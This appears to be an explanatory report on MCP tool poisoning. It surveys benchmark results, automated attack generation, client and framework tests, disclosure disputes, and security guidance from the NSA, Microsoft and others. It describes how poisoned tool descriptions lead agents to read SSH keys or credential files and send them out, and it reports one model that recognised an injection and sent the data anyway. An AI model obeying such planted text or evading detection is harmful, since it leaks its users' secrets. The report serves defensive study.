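Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe *MCPTox* as the first benchmark for tool poisoning on real MCP servers. They collected 353 tools from 45 servers. For each test, they added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tool it tried to call. An attack counted as successful only if the model tried to use a legitimate tool to do the harm, such as a file reader to open an SSH key. The abstract reports 1,348 test cases, but the paper's breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

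The cases fall into three types. In the first, the poisoned tool imitates something useful, such as a clock, and its description instructs the model to read a private file before checking the time. These attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time. In the second, the tool is falsely described as a background security check that applies to every file operation, which worked 26.7% of the time. The third type changes one detail of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, as in Invariant's shadowing experiment. It succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this type is harder for models to detect because the call still matches the request.

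Models obeyed poisoned tools in 36.5% of cases on average over 20 settings. Each setting was a model with its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, switched on or off. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed in 34.3% of cases, and Qwen3-14b with reasoning off in 5.1%.

Models rarely refused. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, recognized and rejected the attack in less than 3% of cases. In most failed attacks, the model ignored the planted text and did what the user had asked. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which the researchers scored as a failed attack because such a call is easier to notice. But Invariant's server received the SSH key through such a call, so the 36.5% figure leaves out some behavior that could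 cause harm.

The wording of an attack also mattered, and its effect varied by model. Adding a tag that marks the text as important, as Invariant had done, raised the average success rate by 2 percentage points. But with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attacks that change a detail of a call succeeded 47.7% of the time without the tag and 6.4% with it.

Wang and colleagues also put attack texts from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that plants instructions in tool results, into tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8b in reasoning mode, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. The model receives a description before the user has asked for anything, so an effective poisoned description has to specify when and why to act, as well as what to do. The InjecAgent texts contained only the command. A model's resistance to injected results is therefore poor evidence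 that it will resist poisoned descriptions.

### Descriptions that an algorithm improves

People wrote or edited the MCPTox attacks and did not tune any of them to a particular target. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from an overlapping team, automated the writing. It focused on implicit tool poisoning, in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool but misuses a legitimate one because of it.

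Their method uses three language models. One writes several candidate descriptions, another plays the victim and receives sample requests, and the third judges whether each description looks malicious. The first model then uses the results to revise the best candidate, for up to three rounds. The researchers tested the finished descriptions on 548 MCPTox cases against 12 model settings. Success rates ranged from 7.4% for Qwen3-8b without reasoning to 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo. In eight of the 12 settings, the automated descriptions beat the handwritten ones by more than 10 percentage points.

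The 84.2% figure needs some caution. Li and colleagues report that handwritten attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5-turbo 48.2% of the time, but MCPTox reports rates of 1.2% to 6.8% for the same type of attack on that model. The two papers agree much better on most other models. On o1-mini, where their figures for handwritten attacks are consistent, automation raised the success rate from 59.5% to 82.9%, so a rate above 80% does not depend on the doubtful GPT-3.5-turbo result. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, each setting was run once, and the paper gives no refusal rate because it counts refusals together with other outcomes.

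The automated texts were also harder to detect. The scanner AI-Infra-Guard, using o1-mini as its model, flagged about 1% of them, compared with 17% of the handwritten descriptions. A second detection method flagged 31% of the automated texts and 77% of the handwritten ones.

### Clients, and the libraries that connect them to models

These two studies tested the model in a plain test program, but users meet it inside a client that has its own instructions, dialogs and filters. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tried four attacks on seven clients in November 2025 and graded each outcome as safe, partial or unsafe. Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. No client was safe against all four attacks, and Cursor was unsafe against every one.

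One attack copied Invariant's adding tool almost word for word. Seven months after the original report, Cursor again read the two files and passed on their contents without a warning. Claude Desktop and the coding assistants Cline and Continue refused. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions at all, and the other two checked them only partly.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently in different clients. Their data support this only weakly. They ran Cursor with its default mixture of models, so its poor results could come from the client, the models or both, and they attribute several safe results to the model's own refusal. Some grades also have little to do with poisoning. The researchers say two command-line clients passed the phishing test because a terminal cannot show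 a clickable link. Cursor and Cline ran a remote script only when the tester explicitly told them to. The paper gives one grade per combination and no rates.

A larger test points the other way. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) examined frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. In July 2026 they combined 12 configurations (11 frameworks and a direct connection to the model) with 18 models and 45 attacks, for 9,720 tests, and actually ran the tools. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests. Nine of the 12 configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the researchers found no code in any of them intended to stop a poisoned description. Each framework copied the text into the model's context unchecked.

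Although those nine configurations had similar averages, a given model's rate typically differed by about 10 percentage points between the best and worst of them, and Llama 4 Maverick's differed by 36.5. The choice of model still made a larger difference, with rates from 0.4% to 49.7%. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites another study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variance in safety.

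The two results are partly compatible, because a finished client can add a dialog or warning that a bare framework lacks. But only Shaikh and Montaruli varied the model and the surrounding software separately, so their finding that the model matters more has better support.

### What the newest tests measured

The July 2026 test provides the most detailed comparison of recent models. A selection from its results:

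| Model | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Shaikh and Montaruli counted an attack as successful if the agent made the call that the attacker wanted. In 255 of the 2,113 successes, a planted secret reached the address that stood in for the attacker's, and in another 487 the agent contacted that address without sending the secret. Most of the remaining 1,371 could not have delivered the secret, because the attack only required the agent to read a file or the malicious tool only logged the call and returned a dummy answer. The 22.9% therefore includes both theft and steps toward it.

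Refusals had become common in at least one model. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 tests (42%), citing the poisoned description as the reason. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed only ten times, but in four of those it identified the text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway.

Success rates also varied by type of attack. A plain instruction to send a credentials file to an outside address worked in 29.2% of tests, while instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement worked in 66.0%. Attacks hidden in invisible characters never worked.

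Some of these rates differ sharply from earlier ones. DeepSeek-R1 obeyed 70.9% of the MCPTox attacks but only 3.6% here. The two tests used different attack texts, tools and definitions of success, so a model's rate in one is a poor guide to its rate in the other. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers could learn from their failed attempts. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They planted their text in emails, files and web pages that an agent read while working, not in tool descriptions. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did the harmful thing and left no sign of it in its final answer to the user. Attacks succeeded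 least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

These rates could be too high or too low. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which few real attackers would know, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But the rates also include attempts that participants never submitted for judging, which lowers them. Of the 67,634 submissions, 12.8% succeeded. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition through August 2026, so these figures describe an early round.

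Gray Swan now also publishes the Frontier Hazard Tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, puts the probability of compromise across 15 injection attacks at 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* calls the same numbers attack success rates. The difference matters because if 2.3% is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks works, the rate for a single attack is far lower.

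Small samples also make these rates uncertain. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra, with no added defense, obeyed one of 43 attacks, or 2.3%. That result is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 12%. The paper warns that a test of this size cannot rank defenses for a model that is already this resistant.

Developers also report on this in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports in its summary that the model did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation it includes. This claim compares the model with its predecessor without giving a rate, and it comes from the company that sells the model. The summary also reports that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some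 malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. A model can evidently become better at resisting planted text while becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Whether more capable models obey more

Wang and colleagues reported that more capable models were often easier to attack, and pointed to the same pattern in AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark that Invariant's Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer helped to build. They argue that the attack exploits a model's skill at following instructions. A weak model may do no harm because it fails to connect a rule in one tool's description with a later request, or fails to make the extra call correctly.

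The evidence that reasoning makes models more vulnerable is strong, but the evidence that size does is uneven. Switching reasoning on raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-32b from 23.7% to 58.5%, and it raised the rate for the other three sizes of Qwen3 as well. Without reasoning, the rate did not rise steadily with size. From the smallest model to the largest, it was 14.0%, 5.1%, 23.7% and 17.2%.

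By 2026, how newer models compared with older ones depended on the developer. In the July test, Anthropic's newer models obeyed far less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which obeyed 12.5% and 14.5% of the time. Mistral Large 3 obeyed more often than Mistral Large 2. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but also the most vulnerable.

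*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares model generations more directly, testing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiments used WebMCP, a related system through which web pages offer tools to agents. Of the six attacks that relied at least partly on how a tool was described, four were less effective against the newer models, with average drops of 13 to 18 points, and two did not change. On one of these attacks, the success rate fell from 75% to 38% for the Claude models but rose from 72% to 78% for the GPT models. Two attacks on weaknesses in the protocol itself still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time against the newer models.

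The published comparisons cannot isolate the effect of training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which a user's request ranks above text from a tool, because they test finished models that also differ in size, data and much else. Anthropic's drop from above 12% to below 2% is consistent with some kind of training having a large effect. Shaikh and Montaruli consider developers' investment in alignment the most plausible cause, but add that differences in how models process text may contribute.

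Every model in the competition proved vulnerable, including SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist injected instructions. Dziemian and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defenses with a reported attack success rate of zero.

### Ten attempts and a hundred

A low rate per attempt can still add up to a high risk. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

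1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the competition, the probability p that a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.005. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is therefore 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. It rises to 39.4% with a hundred attempts and passes 50% at the 139th.

| Rate per attempt | Source of the rate | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
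|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, competition | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 8.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, competition | 58.9% | over 99.9% |
| 22.9% | Average of all tests, July 2026 | 92.6% | practically 100% |

The assumption of independence fails badly when an attacker repeats the same text. Shaikh and Montaruli ran all their tests twice, and 93.5% of them gave the same verdict both times. If each result had been an independent draw with a 22.9% chance of success, only about 65% would have matched. Whether an attack works thus depends mostly on the combination of text, model and software, so a hundred copies of a text that failed once would succeed much less often than the table's figures.

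An average can also hide large differences in difficulty between targets. If one of ten tasks has a 5% success rate per attempt and attacks on the other nine never succeed, the average is 0.5%. After a hundred attempts on a task picked at random, the attacker's chance of at least one success is about 10%, because the attacker almost certainly succeeds on the weak task and never on the rest. If every task had a 0.5% success rate, the chance would be 39.4%. The competition's results were somewhat uneven in this way, since certain combinations of model and task produced no successful attacks.

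Attackers who vary their texts do better. In the competition, the success rate against each model stayed roughly constant as attempts increased, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. This result comes from many people working on many tasks, not one person attacking one user.

Models respond consistently to the same text, so an attacker gains little by repeating one that fails but benefits from finding one that works in advance. The attacker can buy access to the victim's commercial model, test texts in private, and publish only one that works. That text will probably work on many other users of the same model and software, so the success rate of an average text matters less than whether any effective text exists. Li and colleagues automated this kind of search, and descriptions they tuned against one model also worked on others.

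Attempts also take little effort, and the account behind the campaign that Pillar Security found made many in little over an hour. A failed attempt does the attacker little harm if nobody notices it, and a model that silently ignores a poisoned description gives the user no reason to remove the tool. An explicit refusal, such as those from Claude Opus 4.8, can end the series of attempts. A persistent attacker's chances therefore depend on the refusal rate as well as the success rate.

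### Invariant's claim that alignment is not enough

In its May 2025 GitHub report, Invariant Labs argued that alignment, the safety training that makes a model behave as its developer and users intend, was not enough to secure an agent. It cited Claude 4 Opus, then very recent and extensively trained for safety, which followed the instructions in a fairly simple injection. Invariant reasoned that general training cannot anticipate the security needs of every deployment, so the system around the model needs protections to complement the training.

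The later figures support the claim as stated. At least one attack succeeded against every model in the July 2026 test and the competition, and the calculation above shows why a 0.5% success rate may not be low enough for an agent that handles private data.

The choice of model affects how often these attacks succeed. Invariant wrote that the GitHub problem affected any agent using the server, regardless of the model. Any such agent was exposed, but in July 2026 an attack was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed against the worst model as against the best. MCPTox concluded from refusal rates below 3% that existing safety training was ineffective. That was fair for the models of August 2025 but is out of date for Claude Opus 4.8.

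Invariant's reasoning about context has been tested less. Many of the attacks in the July 2026 study told the agent to send a file of credentials to an unknown address, which is suspicious in almost any setting. Invariant's GitHub issue asked for a list of the author's other projects in a README. Whether that is harmful depends on which projects are private and what their owner wants to reveal, which can't be determined from the request alone. The competition came closer to testing this reasoning, because its harmful actions resembled the agent's normal work, such as marking an important email as read. But its designers chose actions that a user would clearly not want, so it did not test requests that are acceptable for one user and damaging for another.

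Protection in the surrounding system, which Invariant recommended as an alternative, is also incomplete. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that searches tool descriptions for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. They filed five reports about the missing checks with four vendors, all of which rejected them. Defensive prompts are unreliable too. *Weighing the Envelope* cites an experiment by Singh and Mittal in which the same defense helped with some models and backfired with others.

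An accidental example from the July test suggests that limits on what an agent's software will carry out may be more dependable. Attacks on the AG2 framework succeeded only 4.6% of the time, and no stolen data reached the attacker's address through it, whichever model it used. The models still requested the malicious calls, but AG2 rarely completed them because of the way it runs tools. Shaikh and Montaruli caution against choosing AG2 for its security, because nobody designed this behavior as a defense and a different configuration would let the calls through.

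## How the reports spread and entered security standards

Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025, and programmers' blogs and forums picked it up within days. By August, when Wang and colleagues measured how often models obeyed poisoned tools, it was the accepted name for the attack. Industry groups and the US National Security Agency (NSA) later drew on Invariant's reports for their own guidance, and some details changed in the retelling.

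### Ordinary flaws in MCP servers

On 29 March 2025, three days before Invariant's first notice, another security company, Equixly, published test results for some of the most popular MCP servers. *MCP Servers* (2025), by the company's chief technology officer, Alessio Dalla Piazza, described mistakes that programmers have known how to avoid for decades. It reported that 43% of the servers tested had command injection flaws, in which outside text ends up inside an operating-system command. Another 30% fetched any web address they were given, which can give an attacker access to machines that only the server can reach. In 22%, a caller could read files outside the intended folder, and 5% had other problems.

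Equixly did not publish the number of servers it tested. Its four figures add up to exactly 100%, so if they were shares of servers, every server would have had exactly one kind of flaw. They are more likely to be shares of all the flaws found, so they may not show how many servers were vulnerable.

These flaws do not depend on a language model. Dalla Piazza pointed out that anyone who can reach an MCP server can call it directly, without an agent. Developers can also fix the flaws one at a time. Equixly reported its findings to the developers and, by its count, 30% released fixes, 45% called the risks theoretical or acceptable, and 25% did not reply.

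### How the terms reached other programmers

Invariant's notice of 1 April soon reached readers outside the security field. By 9 April Stephen Downes, who runs a Canadian website on learning and knowledge, had posted a short summary in which he remarked on how long it had taken to find a problem in MCP servers. He wrote that the attack extracted private keys and sent them to an attacker's email address, but this combines two Invariant experiments, one that stole an SSH key and one that diverted email.

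A post signed by Elena Cross, *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, reached many more programmers. The surviving copy is undated, but it cites Invariant's notice, and Willison wrote on 9 April that it had appeared a few days before. Cross listed the command injection described by Equixly alongside the tool poisoning, rug pulls and tool shadowing described by Invariant, with a short example of each. The list mixes a coding mistake that a developer can fix quickly with three attacks that work on a model even if the server's code is sound.

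Cross also simplified the evidence. She changed Equixly's 43% to "over 43%". Her version of the poisoned adding tool included an instruction to read the two private files but none to pass on their contents. She also left out the false claim that the tool would fail otherwise and the instruction to hide the reading from the user. Cross wrote that agents like Cursor blindly follow such a description, but Invariant had shown Cursor following a longer and more carefully written one.

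The post led to the Hacker News thread in which Luca Beurer-Kellner and others argued about privilege boundaries. Beurer-Kellner said that the post drew on attack scenarios Invariant had described a few days earlier, and that he was an author of the original note. Other readers doubted that Elena Cross existed. A commenter called yismail noted that the account was new that day, that the profile picture looked computer-generated, and that no other trace of her turned up. Another, itchyjunk, noticed that the post listed Cursor, a code editor, among language models. A third, ricardobeat, bet that the post was paid marketing meant to profit from Invariant's report. This evidence was circumstantial, and the commenters did not establish who had written the post.

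Willison's essay of 9 April treated the terms more carefully. Willison praised Cross's title, quoted her on rug pulls and shadowing, and then credited Invariant with tool poisoning and the WhatsApp attack. A reader could easily have concluded that Cross had introduced "rug pull" and "shadowing", which were Invariant's terms.

Willison also published his own simplified version of the adding tool. Its code sends the stolen text to an outside address, so a programmer reviewing the code would find the theft, whereas Invariant's original contained no such line.

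The main publications of these two months appeared in this order.

| Date in 2025 | Publication | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Equixly's survey | Ordinary code flaws in MCP servers |
| 1 April | Invariant Labs' first notice | Tool poisoning, tool shadowing, rug pulls |
| Between 1 and 9 April | The post signed Elena Cross | A short list combining both companies' findings |
| 7 April | Invariant Labs on WhatsApp | Shadowing and a rug pull against a real messaging server |
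| 9 April | Willison's essay | The link to older work on prompt injection |
| 11 April | Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan | A scanner for the attacks |
| 21 and 23 April | Two posts by Trail of Bits | Attacks that take effect on connection, and theft of conversations |
| 26 May | Invariant Labs on GitHub | Toxic agent flows |

### The form of a vulnerability disclosure

Invariant Labs closely followed the usual form of a security advisory, which names the affected product, grades the danger, shows how to reproduce the attack and tells users what to do. It titled its first report a "security notification", called the finding critical, named Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor, and described mitigations. Five days later, it released the attack code. A company's security team has procedures for handling such a document, even if nobody on the team has studied language models.

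On the day of the notice, Beurer-Kellner described the same experiments differently on his own website. He called tool descriptions a "powerful but underappreciated prompt injection vector" and recommended scrutinizing them as closely as user input and untrusted code. This route of attack may exist in any system that shows tool descriptions to a model, whereas the company's notice described a critical vulnerability in MCP itself. Willison's view that these weaknesses are "not inherent to the MCP protocol itself" is closer to the description on Beurer-Kellner's website.

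Invariant Labs' May report used both descriptions. It applied the phrase "critical vulnerability" to GitHub's server three times, twice at the start and once in the conclusion. Further down the page, it attributed the problem to "a fundamental architectural issue" that GitHub could not resolve alone, rather than to a flaw in the server's code. The two statements are compatible if "vulnerability" covers any weakness an attacker can exploit, including one in how someone combines sound parts. But someone who read only the opening would probably have waited for GitHub to release a patch.

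"Critical" is also the highest grade on the usual ten-point severity scale, and INCIBE's entry gave it to the Slack flaw with a score of 9.3. Invariant's GitHub report contains no score, so readers cannot check which assumptions about the victim went into its grade. Whether the user had chosen "Always Allow" matters a great deal, because the demonstration required it.

### Advance notice, and the dispute over Supabase

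Most security researchers report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it before they publish, as Check Point did with the Cursor flaw. Invariant's three reports do not mention any advance notice to Anthropic, Cursor or GitHub, or any reply from them. Invariant may still have notified them, but an advisory normally includes a timeline of these contacts.

There is a reasonable case for publishing at once. Programmers had known about prompt injection for more than two years, so Invariant was not revealing a secret, and no vendor could have removed the underlying weakness during a waiting period. But advance notice would have let vendors start making particular attacks harder before the attack texts were public. For example, Cursor could have shown the full input of a call, and GitHub could have started on the filter it later built for text written by outsiders.

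Vendors and researchers argued openly about this norm later in 2025, over a demonstration involving Supabase, a database company. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, researchers planted instructions in a support ticket. When a coding tool such as Cursor read the ticket through an MCP server with direct access to the database, the instructions could lead it to expose private tables. As in the GitHub case, the attacker used an ordinary channel open to outsiders, and the agent had more access than the attacker did.

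A Supabase engineer who works on its MCP server publicly complained that General Analysis, the security firm that published the attack, had not followed Supabase's responsible disclosure process or answered messages offering to work together. This is only Supabase's side of the dispute.

The engineer also listed the changes Supabase had made a few weeks earlier. Its documentation now encouraged read-only access by default. The server wrapped every database result in text discouraging the model from following instructions in the data, and automated tests checked that even weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 3.5, resisted the attack. The published attacks then stopped working, but the engineer called the changes mitigations and wrote that prompt injection remained unsolved.

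Other programmers found this alarming. One compared the wrapping text to cleaning up a stranger's JavaScript before running it with full trust, an approach that has always failed. Another asked how to explain to a security team that the best available protection was a polite request to the model. A third proposed having one model read the tickets and a second query the database, with ordinary code between them passing on only what fixed rules allow. An instruction in a ticket could then mislead only the first model, which would have no access to the database. But Cursor puts everything into a single context, so its users could not do this without building their own agent.

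The dispute shows that advance notice gives only limited protection against attacks of this kind. Supabase could block the texts that General Analysis had published, which protects customers from anyone who copies that wording. It could not promise to block new texts, and attackers in Gray Swan's competition kept finding them.

### Products that came with the warnings

Most of the companies that publicized these risks also sold protection against them. Invariant Labs launched MCP-Scan ten days after its first notice and cited its own two reports as the reason users needed it. Its WhatsApp report is dated 7 April, but the company must have added the page's banner advertising the scanner after the launch on 11 April. In its GitHub report, Invariant recommended Guardrails and MCP-Scan and twice invited readers to contact it about its early-access program.

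The post signed by Cross went further and recommended a product that it had presented as an idea. Under the heading "What I'd Build on ScanMCP.com", Cross asked readers to imagine a scanner that would show them what their agent sees. A few lines later, she wrote that tools like ScanMCP.com might be their best bet.

These interests do not cast doubt on the attacks, because Invariant published its code and Li and Gao obtained similar results in several clients. But the interests could have influenced the choice of remedies. In the GitHub report, Invariant recommended limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, but wrote that token permissions "often impose rigid constraints" and presented its own product, Guardrails, as the better answer. A company that did not sell Guardrails would probably have been more enthusiastic about a token limited to one repository, which is free and would have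 prevented the demonstrated leak.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's threat list

On 8 January 2026, the governing board of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project at the standards organization OASIS, approved its paper on MCP security. The coalition wrote that it was working with Anthropic and the protocol's maintainers. The paper is voluntary guidance, but it included Invariant's terms in a formal classification.

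The coalition divided its threats into seven that are specific to MCP's design, eight known threats that take a different form in MCP, and nineteen conventional ones. Tool poisoning is in the first group, prompt injection in the second and command injection in the third. Invariant, by contrast, had defined tool poisoning as a form of indirect prompt injection. The division helps an MCP administrator draw up a checklist. It could mislead someone whose agents use another system, because the experiments on LangChain and LlamaIndex showed that a malicious tool can manipulate an agent without MCP.

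In the paper, the coalition also quotes the specification's warning about untrusted "descriptions of tool behavior" to show that tool poisoning is a recognized risk. The warning's scope had been open to debate, and by quoting it this way the coalition treats it as covering every description.

General questions of AI safety and alignment are outside the paper's scope, except for their security implications. One of the seven MCP-specific threats is "overreliance on the LLM", in which developers give a server overly powerful tools because they assume that the model will use them correctly. The coalition warns that even a capable model can be misled by an injection or make an error of judgment without any attacker, and that a user may replace it with a weaker model. The coalition therefore expects developers to plan for a model that behaves badly for any reason, but leaves the study of those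 reasons to others.

Only one of the paper's three example incidents, the Supabase case, involved prompt injection. In the second, in May 2025, a fault at the work-management company Asana let data cross between customer organizations and affected up to 1,000 of them. The third was a flaw in a WordPress plugin that let users gain extra rights through MCP and affected more than 100,000 sites. The Asana and WordPress faults were both in ordinary code, the kind Equixly had warned about, and each put many organizations or sites at risk at once. By contrast, each of Invariant's demonstrations had used a single account that Invariant had set up or controlled.

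### The NSA's guidance of May 2026

The NSA, the US intelligence agency that also advises on protecting government and defense systems, published guidance on MCP in May 2026. It wrote that the protocol had spread faster than its security model had developed, and cited both the coalition's paper and Invariant's reports. The agency also warned that approved servers can often change without a new approval, which is the problem behind rug pulls.

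The NSA listed the WhatsApp and GitHub attacks under "real-world MCP security issues", among risks identified or exploited in the real world. Both were demonstrations on real products with no real victims, but a reader could easily take them for thefts from actual users.

The agency's account of the GitHub attack also gets the central point wrong. It says a lack of fine-grained permissions let "malicious or compromised tools" read private repositories and publish their contents, but Invariant had stressed that the attack works even with fully trusted tools. An administrator worried about compromised tools would check where the server came from, and GitHub's official server would pass that check.

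The NSA made a smaller mistake in its account of the WhatsApp attack, writing that the attack exposed messages "without user notice or approval". In the demonstration, Cursor did ask the user to approve the message, but most of its text was out of sight. An organization that read the NSA's version might conclude that an approval dialog would solve the problem.

Much of the agency's advice works better against conventional attacks than against Invariant's. It recommends running tools in sandboxes, which would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack. Cryptographic signatures on messages do not help when the server is malicious. Checking inputs against a fixed format would not have caught the attacker's phone number, because it was a valid number.

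The recommendation to group tools by the sensitivity of their data is more useful here, because it would have kept the trivia server away from the WhatsApp tools. It would have done less against the GitHub attack, where one server gave access to both public and private repositories. The administrator would also have needed narrower tokens.

The NSA also advises filtering each tool's output and checking it for hidden instructions before passing it to the next tool. In the GitHub attack, this check would come at the right step, but the planted issue looked like an ordinary request to improve a README file. The agency cautions that security proxies that understand MCP are still immature.

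### Microsoft's warning and the OWASP lists

Microsoft published its warning about poisoned tool descriptions on 30 June 2026. Its incident-response team wrote that Invariant had first disclosed the technique in April 2025 and that attackers had used it in 2026 against a growing range of business agents. If so, the attack had moved from demonstration to real use. Microsoft did not identify any affected organization or say how many there were, and its finance-team example is an illustration rather than a documented case. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how common these attacks are.

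Microsoft placed the attack under two entries in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the software-security organization OWASP released in December 2025. Many companies use OWASP's lists to decide which risks to check for. The two entries are tool misuse and weaknesses in the agentic supply chain. The supply-chain entry covers the outside software and services an agent depends on, so a company can assign MCP servers to the people who already vet its suppliers.

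In Microsoft's example, a third party had updated the tool's description after the finance team's approval, and the agent's platform did not ask for approval again. Microsoft called this "silent re-trust" and advised customers to review changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions its owner writes. It also recommended "least agency", which means limiting what an agent may do on its own as well as what it has permission to access. An agent with few permissions can still do harm if it may use them without asking.

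Microsoft stressed that the attack exploits a trust boundary that outside tools introduce, not a vulnerability in its Copilot assistant. Invariant had made a similar argument about GitHub's code. Microsoft's description of the mechanism is fair, but the company also decides whether its platform asks for approval after a tool's description changes. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) brought the warning to general business readers, fifteen months after Invariant's notice.

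### What the protocol's maintainers changed

MCP's maintainers released a new revision of the specification on 28 July 2026. Their announcement emphasized easier scaling and stronger authorization and did not mention tool poisoning (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This emphasis fits the protocol's growth, since developers were downloading its main development kits almost half a billion times a month.

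The revision deals with several of the conventional complaints from 2025. Equixly had objected that MCP put session identifiers in web addresses, where logs could expose them and let an attacker take over the session. The new version has no protocol-level sessions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a client must also tie its credentials to the service that issued them and may not reuse them with another. Akamai, which sells network security, wrote before the release that the update would eliminate session hijacking at the protocol level, unsolicited prompts from servers and weak authentication methods, but warned that the new features would create openings for abuse.

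The Model Context Protocol's rules on tool descriptions barely changed. Its July 2026 tools page still has a capitalized rule about trusting annotations but none about trusting descriptions. The page does not require a client to show the description, record a fingerprint of it or ask for approval again when it changes, and the list of changes adds no such requirement.

Some of the changes make pinning easier, although the maintainers introduced them for other reasons. Servers should now return their tools in a consistent order, so that clients can store the list and reuse work the model has already done on it. The consistent order also prevents false alarms in clients that compare fingerprints of the whole list, since a reordered list would have a different fingerprint. Every tool list now comes with a suggested lifetime, five minutes in the official example. A client that stores the list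 still has the old text when it fetches the new one, so it could detect changes by comparing the two, but the specification does not call for this.

Another new rule relates to a problem Beurer-Kellner had raised on Hacker News, that a server can show altered tools to one particular user. The tools page now forbids a server to vary its tool list between connections, but the list may still vary with the credentials in a request, which usually identify the user. A malicious server could also ignore the rule. The rule is most useful to someone checking a server, who can request the list twice with the same credentials and treat an unexplained difference as suspicious.

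The revision helps more against attacks through honest servers. A server can respond to a call by requesting more input, such as the user's confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer. Inian Parameshwaran, Supabase's head of product, said in the announcement that this would let its tools check with users before running a query that deletes data. GitHub's server could in principle use the same method before it publishes text in a public repository. But a confirmation works only if the user reads it, as the WhatsApp dialog showed, and someone running a malicious server has no reason to request one.

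Removing sessions also creates a new risk. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now gives the model a short code called a handle, which the model passes back in later calls. The maintainers prefer this to keeping session state hidden in the connection because the model can see the handle and carry it from tool to tool. But a poisoned description from another server could also instruct the model to reveal it. On a server without authentication, anyone who has the handle can use it, so the tools page recommends handles that are hard to guess and expire after a limited time, though being hard to guess gives no protection if the model reveals the handle.

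Under the same guidance, developers should state in a tool's description how long a handle lasts, so that the model can consider this before creating one. This advice conflicts with Beurer-Kellner's proposal to rely less on free prose. Honest descriptions will contain more text meant to influence the model's decisions, so they will be harder for a filter to distinguish from poisoned ones.

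## Why vulnerability researchers spoke before alignment researchers

Most of the people who publicized the first MCP attacks were vulnerability researchers, who look for ways an outside attacker can misuse a system. Alignment researchers, who study whether an AI system itself pursues the goals its developers and users intend, had little visible part in the discussion of April and May 2025. The published accounts do not explain why, so any explanation has to be inferred from dates, definitions and what each group wrote.

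### What each group had published by June 2025

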